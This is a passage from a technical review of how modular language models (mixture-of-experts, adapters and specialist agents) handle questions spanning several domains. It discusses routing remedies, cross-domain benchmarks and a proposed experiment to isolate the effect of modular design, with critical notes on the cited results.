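A system can also run more specialists when the router's confidence is low. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a method for models with 16 small adapters in each adapted layer. For each token, CARE adds adapters, starting with the highest-weighted, until their combined weight reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would use two adapters. If all 16 had equal weights, it would need 13, but the method stops at eight. When the selected adapters' outputs differ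 strongly, it can add up to two more. The researchers set the threshold so that CARE averages four adapters per token, the same number as the fixed method they compare it with.

CARE scored 53.7% on ordinary inputs, compared with 52.8% for always using four adapters. On shifted inputs the scores were 53.1% and 50.3%, so flexible selection helped more when the inputs were harder. The AUROC for detecting shifted inputs rose from 0.640 to 0.668, so given one shifted and one ordinary input, the detector ranked about three more pairs in every hundred correctly. All of that gain could come from the adapters' disagreement, which scored 0.668 without the router's entropy.

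"Shifted" here means harder or more ambiguous inputs from the same domains, so the test doesn't cover new subjects. The warning also did little to help decide when to decline. When CARE declined the fifth of shifted inputs with the highest warning scores, accuracy on the rest rose from 53.1% to 53.5%, whereas a perfect warning would have raised it to about 66%.

These figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. In the paper's tables, one comparison method, DoRA, scores exactly 0.6 points higher than another, LoRA, on all 24 tests, which would almost never happen if the results were measured separately.

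### Falling back on the original router

Another approach is to correct the router only where there is evidence for a correction. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, build a memory from reference questions with known answers. For each token, they adjust the routing scores slightly in the direction that makes the correct text more likely, then store the adjusted scores with the token's internal state. When a new token arrives, the system finds the most similar stored state and mixes its scores with the router's own:

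r = (1 − λ) r_router + λ r_memory

The weight λ is the similarity between the two states. It is near 1 for a close match and near 0 if nothing in memory resembles the token. Suppose the router gives an expert a score of 1 and the memory gives it 3. The combined score is 2.8 if λ is 0.9, but only 1.1 if λ is 0.05. The system therefore relies more on the original router as the match gets weaker.

Across six benchmarks, the method raised the overall accuracy of three models by 0.6 to 0.7 points. The experts didn't change, so the gain is evidence that the models had been misrouting some inputs that other experts could handle better. Most of the gain came from questions whose text was hard for the model to predict. On medical licensing questions, OLMoE's accuracy rose 6.3 points on the least predictable third of questions and fell 1.1 points on the most predictable third.

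That pattern supports only part of the transitive-error hypothesis. The router seems to choose worse experts on unfamiliar inputs, but Mars expects the dangerous errors on inputs that look familiar, and the new routing brought little improvement on the most predictable questions. The benchmarks weren't designed to contain misleading resemblances, so questions that do, such as ones about fishing nets and market platforms, might give a different result.

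The fallback itself is harder to judge because the memory and the test questions in the main experiments came from the same benchmarks, so close matches should have been common. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on labelled reference data similar to the test data. When no expert suits the input, falling back to the original router still means using one of those unsuitable experts. FlexOlmo's default to its public expert is closer to a real fallback, because that expert has broad training.

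### What each remedy can catch

The remedies address different failures, and some of them work only in combination.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consult more specialists | Misrouting, if the right specialist ranks just below the chosen one | Coverage gaps |
| Compare the specialists' answers | Errors that only some specialists make | Errors that all of them share |
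| Decline to answer | Any failure that triggers a warning | Failures without a warning |
| Pass the question to a generalist | Misrouting and coverage gaps that trigger a warning | Questions that the generalist also gets wrong |

Declining a question and passing it to a generalist both require a separate way to detect that no specialist fits. A false alarm only adds some computation when the question goes to a generalist, while a system that declines too readily turns away questions it could have answered.

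Disagreement between specialists can reveal misplaced confidence, and Mars recommends checking for it when several specialists have similar routing scores. The same paper explains that this check can fail when one misleading word leads several specialists to make the same mistake, because they then agree on the wrong answer. Suppose two specialists each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of those shared answers are right. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds no information and no wrong answer triggers a warning.

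Specialists in many of these systems are likely to share errors, because adapters share a base model and agents with different roles often run on one model. If that model has learned that glucose monitors never require a prescription, the tax and medical agents may both tell the pharmacist to charge tax.

Disagreement inside a network can also raise false alarms. Saliencro and colleagues measure it as

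D = Σᵢ wᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖² / Σᵢ wᵢ ‖eᵢ‖²

where eᵢ is the output of adapter i, wᵢ is its weight and ē is the weighted average output. Identical outputs give 0. If a tax adapter outputs (4, 0) and a medical adapter outputs (0, 4) with equal weights, D is 0.5, although the two may be supplying exactly the complementary information that the question needs. Comparing complete answers avoids this problem, because two correct answers to the same question should agree.

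Mars proposes two further remedies that don't depend on disagreement between specialists. One is to train specialists on border cases, so that a computing specialist learns to be less certain about questions on fishing nets. The other is a separate small classifier that predicts whether any part of the system is competent to answer. Both could catch an error that all the specialists share, but probably only near borders that resemble those in the training data.

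### Unfamiliar inputs and new combinations

A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares an input with the training data, which works reasonably well for a question about law when the training data contained only school science. The pharmacist's question is different because the training data includes plenty of text about sales tax and plenty about glucose monitors, and only the relation between them is new. A detector that examines each word separately would find nothing unusual. One that uses the whole question might place it between two familiar groups, like the neighbouring science questions that Li and Wicker's router could barely detect.

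An ordinary router's weights can't show whether an input combines familiar domains or falls outside them all, but independent gates, like those in Abu Ayyash's system, could. Two gates near 1 would indicate a combination, which calls for both specialists, while two near 0 would indicate a coverage gap, which calls for a generalist or a refusal.

Recognising that an input combines domains doesn't show whether the system can handle it. Chen and colleagues' marriage and residence adapters were the right two for the question, but they almost always failed when used together. But an unfamiliar input may be easy. A model trained on one set of school science questions can often answer another, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would flag many that the model answers correctly.

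A more useful warning would estimate the chance that the whole answer is right. Builders usually check such estimates on single-domain questions. If a system's confidence is accurate on those, and it multiplies its tax and medical estimates to get one for a combined question, it will be overconfident by exactly the composition gap. Further calibration on single-domain questions can't remove that error, because those estimates are already correct.

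## How cross-domain failure is measured, and what the benchmarks show

To correct this overconfidence, builders first have to measure the composition gap, which takes questions that really combine domains. Several benchmarks now contain such questions, and models usually score lower on them than on single-domain ones. But the combined questions are often harder or of a different type, and the models differ in many ways besides modularity, so a low score alone doesn't show that modular design is at fault.

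### Sessions with up to four domains

Gong and colleagues built XDomainBench from 8,598 sessions containing 52,582 questions. Each session is a conversation on one topic, with about six questions on average. The model receives each question together with the conversation so far, and has no search or other tools.

The sessions cover 20 single domains, 24 pairs, 10 sets of three and 8 sets of four. To choose the combinations, Gong and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each domain's questions, combined domains whose averages lay close together, and checked the results by hand. This method favours closely related domains, such as biology and medicine, or art and music. Law, mathematics and three other domains appear only in single-domain sessions, so no combination includes both medicine and law, as the pharmacist's question does.

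A language model writes the questions, and three models check how difficult each one is and how much it draws on each domain. The difficulty score is

δ = 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3c

where s combines the three models' scores for accuracy, quality and fluency, and c is an estimate of the question's complexity from its embedding. The average for a session's first question rises from 0.39 with one domain to 0.55 with four. So the combined questions are harder, but the score can't explain why. It can be high because the parts are difficult or because only their combination is.

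The table gives results for problems that Gong and colleagues call deterministic, as opposed to open-world. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer.

| Models | Session success, one to four domains | Relative loss | F1, one to four domains | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large models | 38.7% → 27.1% | 30% | 19.8 → 5.6 | 72% |
| Six small models | 32.3% → 25.9% | 20% | 17.3 → 5.7 | 67% |
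| Two MoE models | 82.1% → 42.0% | 49% | 44.0 → 22.9 | 48% |

The large models' average session success falls to 28.1% when a second domain is added, and this drop accounts for nearly all of their loss. Gong and colleagues, however, describe a decline that accelerates as domains are added.

### Whether MoE models lose more

The MoE models lost a larger share of their performance than the large models did when measured by session success, but a smaller share when measured by F1. The session success result would fit the suspicion that modular systems fail on cross-domain inputs. But the two MoE models stayed ahead of the others throughout, so Gong and colleagues conclude instead that MoE architectures excel at complex combinations.

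The two measures disagree partly because they treat long answers differently. A session succeeds if its average recall is at least 50%, where recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "activation energy", a fourteen-word answer that contains both words has a recall of 100%. Its F1 is only 25%, because F1 also penalizes the twelve extra words.

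Mixtral-8x7B, one of the two MoE models, seems to have benefited from this. With one domain, its recall was 56.4% but its F1 was only 22.4, about the same as GPT-5.2's 22.0. Long answers would explain why it succeeded in 74.6% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 42.5%. From one domain to four, Mixtral's F1 fell only slightly, to 19.5. The other MoE model, Qwen3-Next-80B, dropped from 65.7 to 26.3, so an average of the two doesn't describe either model well.

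Long answers can't explain Qwen3-Next's high starting point, since its F1 was high too. Part of the explanation may be that the other models' scores are too low. Most of the source questions in mathematics came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, yet average recall on single-domain mathematics sessions was 7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial Google model, succeeded in 26.9% of single-domain sessions, while Gemma 2, an open model with two billion parameters, succeeded in 30.6%. On multiple-choice questions that combined four domains, the models averaged about 15%, although guessing among four options would score 25%. These results suggest that the scoring missed correct answers or that some reference answers were wrong. The reference answers came from language models that the paper doesn't name, and a model related to one of them might have had an advantage.

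Comparing these groups is also a poor test of modularity. Five of the six large models are commercial systems whose developers haven't fully disclosed their architecture, and some may be MoE models. The sixth, Qwen2.5-72B, is dense. It lost 10% of its session success and 50% of its F1, so the MoE models did worse than it by one measure and about equally well by the other.

On open-world problems, the MoE models' success rate rose from 40.7% with one domain to 48.5% with four, while the large models' fell from 32.1% to 27.9%. These results are weak evidence. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/27 for one domain and of 1/34 for four, so each probably comes from about thirty sessions. Qwen3-Next's figures for one domain are also inconsistent. If 40.7% of sessions reached a recall of 50%, average recall should have been at least 20%, but the paper reports 10.8%. The paper's adjustment for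 question types may account for some of the gap.

### Question types, length and baselines

Reasoning questions make up 8% of single-domain sessions and 72% of four-domain sessions. Gong and colleagues adjust for this difference and also report results for each question type separately. Recall on reasoning questions fell only from 37.5% to 32.9%, and F1 rose slightly, while recall on multiple-choice questions fell by more than half. If models mainly had trouble combining knowledge from several fields, reasoning questions would probably have suffered most.

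Session length and scoring by word matching are easier to rule out as explanations for the decline. Sessions with four domains average 6.2 questions, compared with 6.0 for those with one. Accuracy also fell, from 37.1% to 26.8%, when language models judged the answers by meaning.

For a more direct test, Gong and colleagues looked only at the first question of each session, where no earlier mistake could affect the answer. They compared recall on the combined question with average recall on the single-domain questions behind it. For pairs of domains, recall fell on average from 19.6% on the single-domain questions to 16.3% on the combined ones. It rose for six of the 24 pairs, including biology with medicine, where it went from 34.1% to 48.6%.

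A model's average score across two domains can be too high a baseline for questions that need both. If a model answers 90% of tax questions and 10% of medical ones, its average is 50%, but it can't answer more than 10% of the questions that need both unless the medical part becomes easier in combination. It would therefore fall well short of the baseline even if it combined its knowledge perfectly.

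Multiplying the scores for the parts gives a very different result. Two parts at 19.6% each give a predicted score of about 4% for the pair, so the observed 16.3% would be a large negative composition gap. For four domains, the prediction is about 0.2% and the observed recall is 14.7%. This calculation is rough because recall gives partial credit, but it suggests that many of the combined questions don't require separate success in every domain, or that models tend to fail on all the parts of a question together.

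The benchmark's own summaries are also inconsistent. One gives average session success with a single domain as 40.2% and another as 14.3%, though both average over the models. Both show success falling as domains are added, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

### The weakest-link baseline

A third baseline is the accuracy on the weaker part, min(p_A, p_B). If the accuracies on the two parts are 90% and 80%, this baseline is 80% and the product is 72%. A system that answers 75% of the combined questions correctly is then 5 points below the weaker-part baseline and 3 points above the product.

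The name comes from *Law of the Weakest Link*, in which Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from 2024 and earlier. They chose seven abilities (English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long documents and Spanish) and seven pairs of them, such as coding with reasoning. For each ability and each pair, they drew up a catalogue of tasks, and annotators picked a category at random and wrote a prompt for it. Each set had 100 prompts, with the same intended mix of 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard. GPT-4o rated the models' answers, using three sample answers with human ratings as a guide.

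In 58 cases, a model's scores on two abilities differed by more than three points on a scale of 1 to 100. Its score on prompts that needed both abilities was below both individual scores in 38 of these cases, and between them but closer to the weaker one in the other 20. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 56.8 on reasoning, 51.0 on image recognition and 49.9 on prompts that needed both.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic and isn't specific to language models. If an answer is right only when both parts are right, accuracy can't exceed that on the weaker part, unless that part is easier in combination. The ratings in this test gave partial credit, so a strong ability could have made up for a weak one, but it rarely did so by much. The results are weaker evidence that the models had trouble combining abilities, because pairs of abilities were tested with different prompts, which may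 have been harder.

The Spanish prompts help test whether models score lower on pairs of abilities partly because the prompts are harder. Zhong and colleagues made the prompts for Spanish with reasoning by translating the reasoning prompts, so the problems stayed the same. The published scores work out to an average drop of only 1.6 points on the translated versions, and five of the 17 models did slightly better in Spanish. Across all the tests, models averaged 7 points lower on pairs than on single abilities (58.7 against 65.7). Part of that difference may therefore come from harder prompts, although Spanish may simply be easy to combine with other abilities.

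Zhong and colleagues also used instructions to change one ability at a time. With instructions about images, Claude 3 Haiku gained 3.7 points on image recognition, its weaker ability, and lost 1.4 on reasoning, while its score on tasks that need both rose by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points but lowered image recognition by 1.0, and the combined-task score fell by 3.5. If this holds for modular systems, improving the medical specialist will do little for the pharmacist while the tax specialist remains the weaker one. But the experiment covered only two models and three pairs of abilities.

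### The same question in parts and as a whole

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks each question both whole and in parts, which avoids the problem of different prompts. Its 180 test questions each combine a common-sense choice with one arithmetic operation. A question might list one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, then ask how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical items belong there. The first part asks which items are electrical. The second names those items and asks only for the total, which is five.

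Sixteen representative models solved both parts of a question separately on 80% of the questions, but solved the whole question on only 51%. In about three-quarters of their failures on whole questions, the same model had solved both parts. People without special training had no such gap. The table compares the models that had ordinary instruction training.

| Model | Both parts solved separately | Whole question solved | Gap |
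|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, dense | 66.1% | 35.6% | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense | 68.3% | 33.3% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, dense | 88.9% | 60.6% | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, dense | 90.0% | 73.3% | 16.7 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 87.2% | 61.7% | 25.5 |
| Mixtral with 141 billion parameters, MoE | 90.6% | 66.1% | 24.5 |
| People | 78.9% | 82.8% | −3.9 |

The MoE models' gaps fall within the range of the dense models' gaps, so these results don't suggest that MoE models are worse at combining the two skills. But the models differ in size and training data, and two MoE models are too few to show that the design makes no difference.

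Length explains little of the gap. The arithmetic part is already about as long as the whole question. When Alazraki and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the common-sense part to make it equally long, most models did somewhat worse on it, but still far better than on the whole question. The type of reasoning seems to matter more. On two older benchmarks that combine steps of the same type, either factual or arithmetic, the average gap was about one point or less.

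The separate parts do help the model somewhat, because they show that there is a common-sense step. One sample question asks for the area of floor to mop in a kitchen and a carpeted bedroom. A model may know that people don't mop carpets but fail to use that fact when calculating the area. This is a failure to combine skills, but it happens because the model doesn't notice that a step is needed, which a modular system might handle with a better router or coordinator.

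Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the models use the neurons for arithmetic and make little use of those for common sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important neurons for whole questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic part and by 3% with those for the common-sense part. However, their method identifies neurons that contribute to the correct answer, and the whole question has the same answer as its arithmetic part, such as "5", while the answer to the common-sense part is a list of tools. The shared answer could explain much of the difference in overlap.

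### Benchmarks from 2026

Combined questions also tend to be harder in the newest tests, but these tests don't include the parts as separate questions. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific questions from August, 28 models averaged 38.6% on 602 questions within one main discipline and 32.0% on 514 that spanned several. When the questions were grouped by number of subfields, accuracy was nearly the same for one and two (39.5% and 39.3%), then fell to 32.7% for three and 30.5% for four. Crossing a single boundary between subfields apparently had almost no effect on average accuracy, which would be surprising if combination itself were the main difficulty.

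*NatureBench* (June 2026) tests whether coding agents can match the best published results on research tasks. On the benchmark's scale, the median agent fell short of those results by 0.21 on tasks that crossed disciplines and by 0.13 on the others. Nine of ten agents had a larger shortfall on the cross-disciplinary tasks. But there were only 15 of these tasks, and all the agents attempted the same ones, so a few unusually hard tasks could have produced this pattern.

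*Can LoRA Fusion Support Cross-Domain Tasks in Cloud-Edge Collaboration?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by testing a modular system. The researchers trained separate LoRA adapters for the humanities, the social sciences and STEM subjects, merged two at a time into Llama-3-8B, and tested each pair on 500 multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote each question by combining two from different fields. One question is how a study of squirrels bears on the philosophical claim that people always act out of self-interest. People then checked a sample and removed questions that required knowledge of only one field.

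The merged models did worse than the base model without adapters in seven of nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that current merging methods fail to support cross-domain tasks. But only two of the seven losses exceeded one point, both with the same merging method, and a difference of less than a point on 500 questions means very little.

Wang and colleagues blame conflicts between the adapters. They looked for directions in which both adapters change the model, measured how much those changes disagree, and weakened the conflicting ones. This raised accuracy in eight of nine cases, by up to 3.8 points, and lifted the average for each of the three merging methods above the base model's. But the measured conflict fell by only about 0.2%, a small change to explain the improvement.

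The researchers also put the adapters at a disadvantage by training each one on a copy of the model with 60% of its weights removed, to imitate devices with little memory, and then transferring it to the full model. The adapters may therefore have been poor specialists to begin with. Scores for each adapter in its own field would help settle this, as would scores for an adapter trained on both fields together, but the published comparisons include neither.

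### A comparison that would isolate modularity

To find out how much modular design contributes to the composition gap, a researcher needs a modular system and a generalist that differ in as little else as possible. The test could work like this:

1. Train both systems on the same data with the same amount of computation.
2. Write questions that combine two domains, and split each into two parts that can stand alone.
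3. Ask both systems every part separately and every whole question.
4. Keep the questions whose parts a system answers correctly, and count how often it still fails on the whole.

Step 4 removes failures that come from ignorance of one domain. The failure rate that remains is

G = 1 − P(whole question right | both parts right)

and the effect of modularity is the difference D = G_modular − G_generalist.

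Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with one part about tax and one about medical devices, and two systems that each get a question right only if they can answer both parts.

| | Modular system | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right when asked separately | 800 | 680 |
| Whole question right as well | 560 | 544 |
| Failure rate G | 30% | 20% |

The modular system has higher overall accuracy than the generalist, 56.0% against 54.4%, because its specialists are more accurate on the individual parts, but it is worse at combining them. D is 10 percentage points, so about a third of the modular system's failure rate at combining parts comes from its modular design, and the other two-thirds would remain in a generalist.

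The interpretation of the modular system's 30% failure rate depends on how often the generalist fails. If the generalist failed on 5% of the questions, most of the modular system's failures would come from its design. If the generalist also failed on 30%, the design would make no difference. If it failed on 40%, the modular system would be better at combining domains, even though it fails on 30% of the questions whose parts it can answer.

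The example still has a flaw, because the modular system's 800 questions may include harder ones that are not among the generalist's 680, and those might also be harder to combine. A safer comparison uses only questions whose parts both systems can answer. Suppose there are 600 of these, and the modular system gets the whole question right on 432 and the generalist on 492. The failure rates are then 28% and 18%, and D is still 10 points.

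With only 60 shared questions, the same difference would be six questions. If the generalist alone answered ten correctly and the modular system alone answered four correctly, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. Many of the comparisons described so far are about that small.

The modular system might also fail more often because it is worse at two-step questions in general, even when both steps concern tax. To separate this from the effect of crossing domains, the researcher should include two-step questions within one domain. If the modular system fails on 18% of those and the generalist on 16%, crossing domains adds 12 points to the modular system's failure rate (30 − 18) and 4 to the generalist's (20 − 16). Crossing domains then accounts for 8 points of the original 10-point difference, and a general weakness with two-step questions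 accounts for the other 2.

Comparing results on single-domain and cross-domain questions shows the effect of combining domains only if the questions are otherwise equally hard. *IsoSci* (2026) offers a possible way to match them. It contains 144 pairs of science problems with the same reasoning structure but different subject matter, such as one in physics and one in chemistry. Each problem stays within one science, but a researcher could use the same idea to write two questions that require the same steps, one involving only tax and the other involving both tax and medicine.

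Matching both data and computation can be difficult. FlexOlmo's developers trained two generalists, one matched on data and the other on computation. A careful study would do the same and check whether D has the same sign for both.

### The closest existing studies

Chen and colleagues' experiment with marriage and residence adapters comes closest to this design, because they also trained a single adapter on both sets of facts. But the separate adapters and the single adapter both failed on nearly all the two-hop questions, so any additional harm from dividing the facts would be hard to detect. A better test would use questions that the generalist answers correctly perhaps 80% of the time.

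The merged mathematics and code adapters avoid that problem, and D might be negative for them, since the best merges beat a jointly trained adapter. But the researchers compared overall accuracy and didn't check, for each problem, whether a system could do the mathematics and the coding separately. The merged adapters may have been better at each skill without being better at combining them.

FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX compare modular systems with well-matched generalists, but mostly on single-domain questions. AgentCoMa uses questions that span domains, but its MoE and dense models come from different developers and have different training data. A proper comparison would test the systems and generalists from FlexOlmo or Branch-Train-MiX on questions like AgentCoMa's.

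EMO may be the best candidate for combining them, because its developers also trained a matching standard model without domain experts. Both are MoE models, so comparing them would measure the effect of domain specialists rather than of modularity in general. The questions would have to be fairly easy, because the comparison can use only questions whose parts both models can answer, and both answer fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly.
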